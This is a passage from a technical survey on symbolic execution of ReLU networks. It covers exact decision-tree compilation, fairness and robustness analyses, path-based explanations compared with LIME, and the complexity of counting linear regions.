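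The difference between N1 and N2 is largest in the middle of the square, far from the four corners where the task fixes the answer. The two networks differ by more than 0.3 only within eight regions, which cover a small area near the centre. This result holds for every point in the square, which testing any number of sample inputs could not guarantee.

The tree for N2 − N1 is about twice as large as the tree of either network, although it could have been as large as the product of their sizes. Schlüter and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks are similar. This is weaker evidence than the check with ε, because the size of a difference tree depends on where the boundaries lie and not on the output values. For example, multiplying a network's output by 100 leaves its boundaries unchanged, so the difference tree for the two versions is no larger than the original tree, even though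 their outputs are far apart.

### Listing the inputs that belong to a class

A classifier has to turn continuous outputs into a choice of class. For XOR, the natural rule is to answer 1 if the output is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. No ReLU network can compute this rule, because its output jumps from 0 to 1, but a TADS can express it with one test and two leaves. Composing this TADS with the tree of N1, as Schlüter and colleagues do, gives a tree whose leaves are all 0 or 1. The paths that end in 1 together describe every input that the network assigns to class 1. Schlüter and colleagues call this class characterisation. For more than two classes, the rule is to choose the class with the largest output, and this rule is also piecewise linear.

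A class characterisation starts from an answer and returns the inputs that lead to it. A bank could use one to list every combination of age and income for which its network approves a loan.

Subtracting two such trees shows where two classifiers disagree. N1 and N2 disagree mainly along the borders between the classes, where a tiny difference in output is enough to change the class. In the earlier comparison, their outputs differed most in the centre of the square, but both outputs there fall on the same side of 0.5, so the networks give the same class. The earlier comparison is more useful if people will use the number, and this one is more useful if they will use only the class.

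### The affinitree software and two tests of fairness

Schlüter implemented these operations in affinitree, an open-source tool written in Rust that also works from Python. It stores a tree for each common network operation, composes the trees in the order of the layers and prunes the result as it goes. Users can add their own operations. The group also applies the same idea to other models. In 2025, Alnis Murtovi, Schlüter and Bernhard Steffen published a method for explaining random forests, which are collections of decision trees, by compiling them into decision trees.

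Schlüter first tried affinitree on an invented bank whose staff had discriminated against women. The chance of getting a loan followed the formula

σ(0.5 · income + 0.08 · age − 4 · gender − 30),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, income is in thousands of dollars and gender is 0 for men and 1 for women. The chance is 50% when income equals 60 − 0.16 · age + 8 · gender, so a woman has to earn $8,000 more than a man of the same age. He generated 10,000 applicants and trained 50 networks on them, each with one hidden layer of ten ReLUs and different initial weights.

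For each network, he built one tree with gender set to male and one with gender set to female. He then counted each approval as +1 and each rejection as −1 and added up the 50 trees for each gender, which gives the networks' combined vote at every age and income. All 50 networks had picked up the bias, and most of their boundaries were close to the one in the formula. A network trained on data without the bias made almost the same decisions for men and women.

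Schlüter gives the example of a man and a woman who are both 50 and earn $50,000, and says the man would get the loan while all the networks would reject the woman. But his formula gives the man only about a 27% chance of getting the loan, so an income of $55,000, between the two thresholds of $52,000 and $60,000, would make a clearer example. The experiment is mainly a check on the method, since he put the bias into the data himself.

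**Census data.** The UCI Adult dataset comes from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Schlüter trained a network with four hidden layers of ten ReLUs on six numerical attributes and sex, with a penalty during training to make it fairer. The network classified 83.5% of the test data correctly, but it predicted a high income for 23% of the men and only 3% of the women. Among people who earned more than $50,000, it identified 54% of the men and 23% of the women.

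These figures come from counting predictions, which doesn't require a tree. The tree shows for which people the prediction changes if only their sex changes. Schlüter built a tree for each sex and subtracted one from the other, so that a leaf holds 1 where men have the advantage, −1 where women do and 0 where sex makes no difference. He limited the analysis to people whose numerical attributes all lie within one standard deviation of the average, which excludes, for example, people who are unusually old or work unusually long hours.

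| Tree | Nodes without optimisation | Nodes with optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Network with sex set to male | about 2.2 trillion | 81,803 |
| Network with sex set to female | about 2.2 trillion | 10,789 |
| Difference of the two smaller trees | about 882 million | 808,713 |

This large reduction makes an exact answer possible for a network with 40 ReLUs, but a tree with 808,713 nodes is still too big for anyone to read from top to bottom. Schlüter therefore made pictures by taking individual people from the data and varying two of their attributes while keeping the others fixed.

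Changing only the sex changed the prediction for roughly 10% of the people in the training data and 13% in the test data. For 1,314 such people in the test data, he computed what share of each two-attribute picture showed unequal treatment. The largest share favouring men was 72%, for a person whose age and weekly working hours he varied, and the largest favouring women was 6.85%. Running the network twice per person would also have found the 10% and 13%. The trees add the exact extent of the unequal treatment around each person, but the 72% is the most extreme case and doesn't show what is typical.

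### Mapping the surroundings of adversarial examples

Schlüter's other application concerns robustness. He trained a network with three hidden layers of 15 ReLUs on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel grey images of clothing. It classified 84.9% of the test images correctly. He then used a standard attack to search 50,000 training images for adversarial examples. The attack moves an image a set distance in the direction that increases the network's error fastest. With a very small distance of 0.01, it succeeded on 111 images.

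A tree over 784 inputs would be far too large, so he cut a flat, two-dimensional slice through the space of images. One axis of the slice is the direction of the attack, and the other is the direction in which the images in the dataset vary most. Every point on the slice is an image. He put the linear map from the slice to the pixels in front of the network, which gives a network with only two inputs. Most of the original paths then become infeasible because their regions don't intersect the slice. The remaining tree shows exactly which class the network gives to every image on the slice.

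In Schlüter's four slices, the errors fill large areas that continue in the direction of the attack. Some confusions are understandable, such as an ankle boot taken for a sneaker, but others are not, such as a coat taken for a bag or a pair of trousers. Schlüter concludes that the attack directions point to systematic weaknesses, possibly because there were no training images in those parts of the space. The maps are exact, but they cover only four planes in a 784-dimensional space, and he centred each one on an error he had already found. They can therefore show that large areas of error exist, but not how common they are.

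## What does the path of a single input reveal?

The tree for a whole network soon becomes too large to build, but following one input takes little computation, however many paths there are. Software testers call this concolic execution, a blend of "concrete" and "symbolic". The program runs on an actual input and keeps the symbolic formulas alongside the numbers. At each branch, the actual value determines which way to go, so the run never forks. For a ReLU network, the result is the exact linear formula that produced the output, and the region of inputs that share this formula.

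### Carrying coefficients through the network

In DeepCheck, Gopinath and colleagues keep an array of coefficients for every neuron, with one entry for each input. Each entry is how much the neuron's value changes when that input rises by one. The arrays follow the same rules as the matrix W in a full symbolic run, except that the given input determines whether the active or the inactive rule applies at each ReLU. In the example network with seven ReLUs, the input a = 5, b = 1 activates h₁, h₂, z₁ and z₂, and the output's array is (1, 6). These are the coefficients of a + 6b − 16, the formula already found for this path. Tracking the biases in the same way gives the constant −16.

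One can also find an input's coefficient by multiplying the weights along each chain of active neurons from that input to the output, then adding the products. For b, the chain through h₁ and z₁ gives 2 · 1 · (−1) = −2, the chain through h₁ and z₂ gives 2 · 1 · 3 = 6, and the chain through h₂ and z₁ gives (−2) · 1 · (−1) = 2, for a total of 6.

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) give formulas for the number of multiplications this calculation takes in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. By these formulas, a network with 784 inputs and four further layers of ten neurons needs about 8,000 multiplications to process an image, and about 235,000 more to find the image's formula and region. A computer does this in a fraction of a second.

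### The coefficients are the gradient

The gradient of an output is the list of rates at which it changes as each input changes on its own. Where the network computes a + 6b − 16, these rates are 1 and 6, the same as the coefficients. The two match on every path, because the partial derivatives of a linear function are its coefficients. Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues point this out in *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks* (2019), a later paper on DeepCheck, and add that any existing gradient method could supply the coefficients. Deep-learning software already computes gradients for training, so symbolic execution isn't needed to get the coefficients alone.

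The path also gives the region where the gradient is exact. A gradient alone describes only the immediate surroundings of a point, without showing how far from the point it remains accurate. In the example, the region is where a + 2b > 6 and a > 2b. With a fixed at 5, the output rises by exactly 6 per unit of b from b = 0.5 to b = 2.5. If both inputs can change, the gradient is exact for every input within about 0.45 of (5, 1), which is the distance to the nearest boundary.

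The path also determines the constant term. At (5, 1), a contributes 1 · 5 = 5 and b contributes 6 · 1 = 6, for a total of 11, but the output is −5. The difference of −16 comes from the biases, so an explanation that lists only the inputs' contributions doesn't add up to the output.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computed matrices for Llama 3 and several other open-weight models that reproduce the output for a given text with a relative error of about one in a million. He did this by freezing the non-linear parts of each model at the values they take for that text. These parts change smoothly with the input, so the matrices are right for that text but not for texts close to it. In a ReLU network, the linear map usually holds across a region around the input, because a small change in the input usually doesn't switch a ReLU on or off.

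Other methods now commonly use the local formula. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) multiplies the active weights for one input to get the formula, then bases a fairness analysis on it. *Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) presents the formula's coefficients directly as the explanation of a prediction, in networks whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers.

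An exact coefficient can still hide part of what happens inside the network. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, give the example of a small network that computes

(x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂ − 4) + 1 = 5 − 2x₁

when all its neurons are on. The input x₂ drops out of the formula, although two neurons depend on it, because one pushes the output up and the other pushes it down by the same amount. Lim and colleagues object that such a formula mixes evidence for and against the predicted class. They explain a decision through a selected group of connected neurons that favour it, which here leaves x₂ − x₁. This explanation credits x₂ with raising the output, but changing x₂ within the region has no effect on the output at all. It describes one part of the computation, and anyone who wants to know how the network will respond to a change still needs the full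 formula.

### Scoring the pixels of a digit

Gopinath and colleagues tried DeepCheck on a network with 784 inputs, one for each pixel, followed by four layers of ten neurons. They trained it on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it reached an accuracy of 92%. They then picked ten of these images, one for each digit, and followed the path of each. The network's last layer gives a score to every digit, and the highest score determines the label. DeepCheck takes the formula for the winning score and rates the pixels in three ways:

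| Name | Calculation | Pixels that come first |
|---|---|---|
| co | coefficient | those that raise the score most when they get brighter |
| abs | coefficient without its sign | those that change the score most in either direction |
| coi | coefficient times the pixel's value | those that contributed most to the score of this image |

The coi rating depends on the image, while the other two ratings are the same for all images on the path. In the seven-ReLU network, the inputs (5, 1) and (9, 1) lie on the same path, and b has the larger coefficient for both. But the coi ratings of a and b are 5 and 6 for (5, 1) and 9 and 6 for (9, 1), so b ranks higher for the first input and a ranks higher for the second.

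When Gopinath and colleagues highlighted the top 5% of pixels (39 per image), the coi rating followed the shape of the digit most closely. They conclude that the highlighted pixels help explain the decision. This is weak evidence because black background pixels have the value zero, so their coi rating is zero whatever their coefficient. The rating would favour the digit's strokes even if the coefficients were random. In their 2019 paper, they concede that the success of coi on these images "seems a little obvious" for this reason.

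### Changing the label without changing the path

DeepCheck also looks for single pixels that can change the label. It treats one pixel as a symbol and keeps the other 783 at their actual values. It then requires that every ReLU stay on or off as before, that another digit get the highest score, and that the pixel stay within its permitted range. These conditions are all linear inequalities in one unknown. The constraint solver Z3 either finds a value that satisfies them or shows that none exists.

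The same search can be done by hand on the seven-ReLU network. Suppose a positive output means "yes" and any other output means "no", so the answer for (5, 1) is "no". With a fixed at 5, the path condition becomes 0.5 < b < 2.5. The output, 6b − 11, is positive when b is above 11/6, or about 1.83. Any b between 1.83 and 2.5 therefore changes the answer to "yes" without switching any ReLU.

All ten MNIST images had at least one pixel that could change the label in this way:

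| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels that can change the label | 25 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 36 | 1 | 47 | 2 | 3 |
| Share of them in the top 5% by coi | 64% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 31% | 100% | 40% | 100% | 67% |
| Rank of the first one by coi | 1 | 6 | 19 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 19 | 13 |

The image of a 3, for example, has only one such pixel, and turning it black changes the label to 8. The pixel ranks 21st by coi, whereas a search from the top left corner takes 346 attempts to reach it.

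For four of the ten images, the top 5% contained every pixel that could change the label, and for seven it contained at least two thirds of them. The ranking left out more than half of these pixels for the images of 5 and 7, which had the most. Over all ten images, the top 5% contained about 60 of the 126 such pixels, compared with about 20 for each of the other two ratings and about six expected from a random choice of the same size. One likely reason for the difference is that lowering the correct digit's score often means darkening a pixel that supports it, and only a bright pixel can get darker.

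The ranking also makes it practical to search for pairs of pixels that can change the label. An image of 784 pixels has about 307,000 pairs, but the top 39 pixels form only 741. Among these, Gopinath and colleagues found between 48 and 651 such pairs per image. For seven of the ten images, the two highest-ranked pixels formed such a pair.

The search covers only changes that stay on the original path, so the counts in the table are lower limits. In the seven-ReLU network, raising b to 3 also changes the answer to "yes", but the input then follows another path, so this kind of search would miss it. The 2019 paper describes a search that finds no solution as proof that the network is robust to changes in the chosen pixels, but the proof covers only changes that leave every ReLU in the same state.

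Gopinath and colleagues found that a network can mislabel an image that follows the same path as a correctly labelled one, which they had not expected. Tests that try to switch on as many different neurons as possible would overlook these errors, because the same neurons are active for both images. By contrast, a standard gradient attack on the same image of a 3 changed almost every pixel of the digit and ended on a very different path.

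These results cover only ten images and one small network, so they show that the method works but not how common such weak points are. Some MNIST networks make far fewer errors than this one.

In the 2019 paper, Gopinath and colleagues applied the method to a network that classifies 30-word extracts from film reviews as positive or negative with 76% accuracy. The network represents each word as 30 numbers, and a word's rating is the sum of its numbers' ratings. DeepCheck treats the numbers of the highest-rated words as symbols, solves for values that change the classification, and replaces each of those words with the real word closest to the solution. In one negative review, replacing "irritating" with "stupid" and "this" with "mode" made the network classify it as positive. Gopinath and colleagues say that attacks need fewer changes when words are chosen by rating than when they are chosen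 at random. In their results, this was true for seven of eleven reviews, while random choice needed fewer changes for the other four.

### From DeepCheck to NeuroSPF

*NEUROSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to more kinds of network. The tool translates models from Keras, a deep-learning library, into Java and runs them in Symbolic PathFinder, an established symbolic execution tool. It handles convolutional layers, which slide a small set of weights across an image, and pooling layers, which condense neighbouring values into one. In a demonstration on MNIST, the researchers made one pixel near the centre of an image symbolic. After 54 seconds, the tool found that raising the pixel's value from 0 to 218 changed the network's label from 8 to 9.

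NeuroSPF can also treat weights as symbols, which could help engineers repair a faulty network. If the input is fixed and only the weights of one layer are symbolic, each path still gives linear conditions, now on those weights. The conditions would not be linear if the inputs were symbolic too, because they would contain products of unknowns.

Usman and colleagues also timed the translated networks. A 15-layer network with 890,000 parameters took 0.1 seconds to label 100 small colour photographs in Keras and about 32 minutes in NeuroSPF. The unmodified Symbolic PathFinder did not finish within an hour. Usman and colleagues warn that these times don't show how well the symbolic analysis itself would scale, and they expect that the tool could not handle making all the inputs symbolic.

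### Comparing the exact formula with LIME

LIME, a widely used method that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, also explains single decisions with a linear model. It generates many altered copies of the input, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. LIME works with any classifier, even one whose weights are secret, but its linear model only approximates the classifier.

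The single neuron max(0, 2x − 6) shows how a path's formula differs from a fitted line. At x = 3.5, the path gives the formula 2x − 6, which is exact for all x above 3. An ordinary least-squares line through evenly spread samples between 2.5 and 4.5 has a slope of about 1.7 instead of 2, and at x = 3.5 it gives 1.125, while the neuron outputs 1. The fitted line averages over the flat piece below 3 and the rising piece above it, so its slope matches neither piece. It can still be useful for a rough picture of a wider area.

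Chu and colleagues compared LIME with OpenBox, their own method for calculating the exact formula. OpenBox finds the activation pattern of each input and reuses the formula for other inputs with the same pattern. They trained networks with ten hidden neurons on two pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST: ankle boots and bags, which are easy to tell apart, and coats and pullovers, which are harder. LIME was too slow to process all the test images within 24 hours, so they used a sample of 600 for each pair.

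OpenBox matched the network's predictions on every image. This was certain in advance, because OpenBox computes the same function as the network in a different form, but Chu and colleagues present it as evidence for OpenBox. LIME's predictions differed from the network's a little for boots and bags and a lot for coats and pullovers, and some were below 0 or above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

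They also compared each image's explanation with that of its nearest neighbour. For about half the images, OpenBox gave both the same coefficients because the two images lay in the same region. LIME's explanations for neighbouring images were less similar than OpenBox's on all the images. The network had only ten hidden neurons, which favours OpenBox in this comparison, because more neurons would divide the input space into smaller regions and separate more neighbours.

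In the most informative comparison, Chu and colleagues set the pixels that each method weighted highest to zero and measured how much the network's prediction changed. On both pairs of classes, zeroing OpenBox's pixels changed the predicted probability more on average than zeroing LIME's, and it changed the label of more images. The gap was wider for boots and bags, where the network gave most images a probability very close to 0 or 1. Altered copies of these images got almost the same prediction as the original, which left LIME little variation from which to estimate its weights.

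Sometimes almost the whole dataset follows a single path. Chu and colleagues also trained networks whose weights were constrained to be non-negative and mostly zero. In the network for coats and pullovers, 7,874 of the 8,000 training images fell into the same region, and that region's formula classified 89.4% of them correctly. An ordinary linear classifier they trained on all 8,000 images got 84.7% right. The network did better by putting a few difficult images in separate regions, which Chu and colleagues compare to a "divide and conquer" strategy. In the constrained network for boots and bags, 7,988 of the 8,000 images shared a region, and two of its ten inequalities were enough to define it.

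### The smallest change that reverses a decision

When a network rejects a mortgage application, a list of coefficients is of little use to the applicant. In *Interpreting Neural Network Judgments via Minimal, Stable, and Symbolic Corrections* (2018), Zhang, Solar-Lezama and Singh argue that the applicant should instead get a correction, meaning a change that would turn the rejection into an approval. The correction should be as small as possible. It should also be stable, so that an applicant who is told that 10% less debt would be enough is not rejected again after reducing it by 11%. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a range of acceptable values and describe it with inequalities.

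Their tool, Polaris, uses a standard attack method to find one nearby input that the network accepts. It determines which ReLUs are on for that input and writes down the inequalities that define the region with the same on/off pattern, plus one that requires the network to accept. Since the accepted part of one region may be small, Polaris also tries the neighbouring regions. It switches one ReLU in the pattern and asks a linear programming solver whether the boundary between the two regions contains an accepted input. If it does, the accepted areas on the two sides are connected, because the output of a ReLU network is continuous. Polaris adds the new region and continues until it has 100 regions or finds no more. Finally, it places a triangle or a box inside the combined accepted area and enlarges it step by step.

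Zhang and colleagues tested Polaris on three networks, with 100 rejected inputs for each:

| What the network judges | ReLUs | Inputs | Corrections found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whether an applicant will fail to repay a mortgage | 1,000 | 21 | 85 | 22 minutes |
| whether a program can prove a theorem efficiently | 800 | 51 | 81 | 2 minutes |
| whether a drawing is an accurate copy of a cat | 4,096 | 512 | 75 | 13 minutes |

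For mortgages and theorems, Polaris could change any two of five selected inputs at a time, because Zhang and colleagues think larger combinations are hard for people to understand. For the drawings, it could add up to five lines, and two were enough on average.

Every input inside the final shape is certain to get a positive decision, because the shape lies entirely within regions for which Polaris has the exact formula. The correction may not be the smallest possible, because the attack method that finds the starting point doesn't guarantee that. When Polaris finds nothing, a correction may still exist. Raising the limit of 100 regions to 2,000 more than doubled the area of the correction for three of four mortgage applications, and one of these searches went through 1,325 regions.

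A correction shows an applicant how to change the network's decision, but making that change does not necessarily make them more likely to repay. Zhang and colleagues used a mortgage network that its training had made very cautious. It flags 90% of the people who fail to repay, but only 6% of the people it flags fail to repay, so most of the rejected applicants would have repaid their loans without changing anything.

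### Regions with a guaranteed answer

Inputs that follow the same path share one formula but can still get different answers, as the search by hand in the seven-ReLU network showed. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) look for regions where every input is guaranteed to get the same class, even if these regions span many paths.

A solver first proves that the network assigns the given input to its predicted class and no other. The proof usually doesn't need the exact value of every input feature. Craig interpolation, a technique from logic, extracts from the proof a weaker condition that still rules out the other classes. This condition can relate several features to one another. For a network that predicts heart attack risk, for example, it can link age to cholesterol, whereas earlier methods with similar guarantees could only give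 a separate range for each.

The heart network has 13 inputs and 50 hidden neurons, and an explanation took 0.04 seconds on average. An explanation for an MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons took about ten seconds. The conditions contain about 51 inequalities for the heart network and 209 for the MNIST network. Labbaf and colleagues shortened the heart network's conditions to about four inequalities, which took 17 seconds per patient. The same simplification did not finish within the two-hour limit on the MNIST network.

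## How many paths does a network have?

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, so 10 ReLUs allow 1,024 patterns and 40 allow about a trillion. Schlüter and Nolte identify this path explosion as the main reason symbolic execution of networks takes so much computation.

A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ linear regions, because each region needs at least one activation pattern of its own. Most networks with few inputs have far fewer regions than this, as in the example with seven ReLUs. The size of the gap depends on the number of inputs, the arrangement of the layers and the weights.

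### One hidden layer

A ReLU in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary. With two inputs this boundary is a line, with three it is a plane, and in general it is called a hyperplane. The paper *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) therefore asks into how many regions n hyperplanes split space. The mathematician Thomas Zaslavsky had answered this in 1975. In a space with d dimensions, the largest possible number is

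C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The hyperplanes reach this number exactly when they are in general position, which roughly means that shifting them slightly doesn't change the count. Random hyperplanes almost always are. Parallel lines are not, and neither are three lines through one point.

For two inputs, one can derive the formula by drawing the lines one at a time. A new line crosses each of the k existing lines once. These crossings divide it into k + 1 stretches, each of which cuts one region in two. Ten lines therefore give 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions, which matches the formula's 1 + 10 + 45. The remaining 968 of the 1,024 patterns cover no area.

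More inputs leave more room for patterns. These are the largest numbers for a single layer of ten neurons:

| Inputs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | 11 | 56 | 176 | 638 | 1,024 |

With ten or more inputs, all the patterns can occur. To give the ten neurons particular pre-activation values, we solve ten linear equations in at least ten unknowns, which normally have a solution. We can therefore choose the sign of each neuron's value independently.

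This matters for images because they have so many inputs. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so it is geometrically possible for a first hidden layer of 100 neurons to produce all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰, but some of these need pixel values outside the permitted range. The 60,000 training images can follow at most 60,000 paths, but a full symbolic execution has to cover every possible input.

### How depth multiplies regions

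In a deeper network, a single neuron can switch on and off many times as the input changes. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) explains this as folding. If you cut once through a folded sheet of paper, you find two cuts when you unfold it. Similarly, a layer can fold the input space by giving different inputs the same output. For example, taking the absolute value of both coordinates folds the plane twice and lays its four quadrants on top of one another. Any boundary a later layer creates on the folded plane then appears in all four quadrants.

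The zigzag function from Schlüter's thesis shows how quickly the number of linear pieces can grow when layers are stacked. Its six ReLUs map each of the six intervals between x = 0 and x = 6 onto the numbers from 0 to 1. Multiplying the result by six and feeding it into a second zigzag repeats the second zigzag's six pieces in each interval of the first. The combined function therefore has 36 pieces between 0 and 6, plus a flat piece on either side. It uses 12 ReLUs, while a single layer of 12 ReLUs with one input has at most 13 regions.

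Montúfar and colleagues generalize this construction. Consider a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n₁, …, n_L neurons, each layer at least as wide as the input. With suitable weights, it has at least

⌊n₁/d⌋ᵈ · … · ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋ᵈ · [C(n_L,0) + … + C(n_L,d)]

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Every layer except the last divides its neurons into d groups, one for each coordinate, and each group folds its coordinate as many times as it has neurons. The last layer cuts up the folded space like a single hidden layer. For two inputs and two layers of ten neurons, the formula gives 5² · 56 = 1,400 regions. A single layer of 20 neurons can have at most 211.

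These counts rely on carefully chosen weights. Slightly changing the weights doesn't destroy any region, so random weights have some chance of producing as many, but Montúfar and colleagues note that this chance may be very small. More layers don't always give more regions. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) shows a network with two inputs and three layers of two ReLUs that has 20 regions, while a single layer of six ReLUs can have 22.

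### Upper limits for deep networks

To find an upper limit, one can follow the network layer by layer. Inside a region that the first layer has created, each neuron of the second layer has a single flat boundary. Ten such neurons can therefore cut the region into at most 56 pieces if there are two inputs, and two layers of ten can create at most 56 · 56 = 3,136 regions. Serra and colleagues also improve the lower bound by folding each coordinate once more per layer, which guarantees 6² · 56 = 2,016 regions for some choice of weights. The true maximum lies between these two numbers:

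| Two inputs | One layer, maximum | Layers of ten, maximum | All on/off patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 neurons | 211 | between 2,016 and 3,136 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 neurons | 466 | between 72,576 and 175,616 | about 1.1 billion |

For networks with many inputs, Serra and colleagues found a tighter upper bound by accounting for inactive neurons. If every neuron in the first layer is off, the second layer receives only zeros, so it can add just one pattern. If three neurons are on, the second layer's inputs vary in at most three dimensions, so its boundaries can cut the region into fewer pieces than if more neurons were on. A narrow layer near the input therefore limits the number of paths through the whole network, which is consistent with Schlüter's finding that more paths are infeasible after narrow layers.

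A shallow network can therefore have more regions than a deep one with the same number of neurons if the inputs outnumber the neurons. With 784 pixels as input, a single layer of 22 neurons can have all 2²² = 4,194,304 regions. For two layers of 11 neurons, Serra and colleagues' upper bound is 2,449,868. The deep network still has many possible paths, but for small networks on images, depth is not the reason the number is so large.

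### Typical networks

The maximum describes the worst case, and networks don't usually come close to it. Hanin and Rolnick studied the average number of activation regions in networks with random weights and biases. For a network with N neurons and d inputs, they prove that the average number per unit of volume, in any sufficiently large cube, is at most

(T·N)ᵈ / d! if N is at least d, and 2ᴺ otherwise.

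The constant T depends on the network's gradients and biases. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The weights have a continuous random distribution.
- The biases are also continuously distributed, even once the weights and the other biases are known.
- The gradients of the neurons are not too large on average.
- The biases are not too concentrated around particular values.

It also requires every weight to be a separate number, so it doesn't cover convolutional layers, which share weights. Hanin and Rolnick believe a similar result holds for convolutional networks but have not checked the details.

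The exponent in the bound is the number of inputs and doesn't depend on depth. A less formal argument in the same paper gives an estimate of about Nᵈ/d! regions over the whole input space, the same as for a single layer. For two inputs and two layers of ten neurons, this is 20²/2 = 200 regions, about a tenth of the number possible with the best choice of weights.

The case of one input shows why the average is so low. A new region begins wherever a neuron switches on or off. A neuron switches many times only if the value it tests repeatedly rises and falls across zero. This happens in the double zigzag because all its weights are coordinated, which random weights rarely are. Hanin and Rolnick argue that gradient-based training also has difficulty finding such weights. Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025) note in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* that there was still no exact formula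 for the expected number of regions, so they study the case of one input.

Nothing guarantees that T stays small during training, so the evidence about trained networks comes from experiments. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST and counted the regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2, fell slightly, and then recovered over 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They also tried to increase the count by training networks to memorize random labels for points in the plane. For three layers of 32 neurons, the estimate is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. Memorizing more labels increased the count, but never by more than a small factor. Different learning rates and initial weights made little difference.

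All these counts are for lines and planes. The same estimate becomes hopeless as the number of inputs grows, as these figures for 1,000 neurons in a single layer show:

| Inputs | Regions in general position |
|---|---|
| 2 | 500,501 |
| 3 | about 167 million |
| 10 | about 3 × 10²³ |
| 784 | about 10³⁰¹, almost all of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns |

The "surprisingly few" activation patterns in Hanin and Rolnick's title are few only relative to the maximum, which is 2ᴺ for a network with N neurons. Their result is encouraging for a network that judges loan applications on two or three numbers. For an image classifier with fewer neurons than pixels, their bound equals the maximum, so it gives no reason to expect fewer paths.

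### Where the regions go during training

The regions can move during training even if their total number stays stable. According to *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026), Humayun and colleagues measured the density of regions near the data and found that, late in training, regions move away from the data points towards the decision boundary, where the network changes from one class to another. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes the same drop in density near the data and reports that the networks became more robust to adversarial examples as it happened.

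In the kernel regime, however, a network fits its data with only tiny changes to its weights, and its regions hardly change either.

If regions do become sparser around the data, the formula for a typical input should hold over a larger area in a network that has trained for longer. This would make single-path explanations more useful, but it wouldn't necessarily shrink the tree for the whole network, which must also include the regions that have moved elsewhere.

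### Patterns, regions and formulas

The six definitions of a linear region that Stargalla and colleagues collected form a chain in which each count is at least as large as the next:

1. all activation patterns that some input produces;
2. patterns whose inputs fill a region of full dimension, such as an area in the plane;
3. convex pieces, using as few as possible and requiring them to fit together along whole faces;
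4. connected open regions with a single formula, which exclude their own boundaries;
5. connected closed regions with a single formula, which include their boundaries and can join up along a line or at a point;
6. distinct formulas, wherever they apply.

The seven-ReLU example has 24 patterns by the first definition, 13 by the second and 10 distinct formulas by the last. The first two counts depend on how the network is built, while the other four depend only on the function it computes. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so it has one formula and one region, but its two ReLUs produce three patterns, one for positive x, one for negative x and one at zero.

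One formula can also apply in separate places. The function

ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

is zero up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, falls back to zero at x = 2 and stays there. It has four patterns and four regions, but only three formulas, because the two flat ends share one.

The number of patterns determines how much work symbolic execution has to do, while the number of formulas is a better measure of how much there is to understand. Hanin and Rolnick prove that with typical weights, most activation regions have different gradients, so the two numbers differ little. We therefore can't expect merging paths with equal formulas to make a large trained network manageable.

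### Why counting is hard

Stargalla and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computation, no method can count regions quickly for every network. Even for one hidden layer, counting regions is #P-hard by all six definitions, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose individual solutions are easy to check. The proof takes a problem already known to be #P-hard, counting the pieces that hyperplanes divide space into, and converts it into counting the regions of a network with one ReLU per hyperplane.

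Checking whether a one-layer network has more than one region is easy, though. Each ReLU bends the function along its boundary, and only other ReLUs with the same boundary can cancel that bend. An algorithm can group the ReLUs by boundary and check whether the bends in each group cancel.

With two hidden layers, even this question becomes NP-complete under the last four definitions. Stargalla and colleagues prove this using SAT, the famously hard problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula such as "x₁ or x₂, and not x₁". For any such formula, they build a network with one input per variable that outputs zero everywhere except close to the combinations that satisfy the formula. If no combination does, the network is zero everywhere and has a single region. Otherwise it has at least two, so a fast way to check whether a network has more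 than one region would also solve SAT quickly.

Even approximating the number of regions is hard. Stargalla and colleagues construct a network with n inputs and three hidden layers that has either one region or at least 2ⁿ + 1, depending on whether the formula has a solution. Distinguishing these two cases is NP-hard, even though for 20 inputs the difference is between one region and more than a million.

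The same networks show that checking whether two networks compute the same function is hard. There is a fast method for networks with one hidden layer, but with two or more the problem is coNP-complete. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no exact method, including the difference trees of Schlüter and colleagues, can be fast for every pair of networks.

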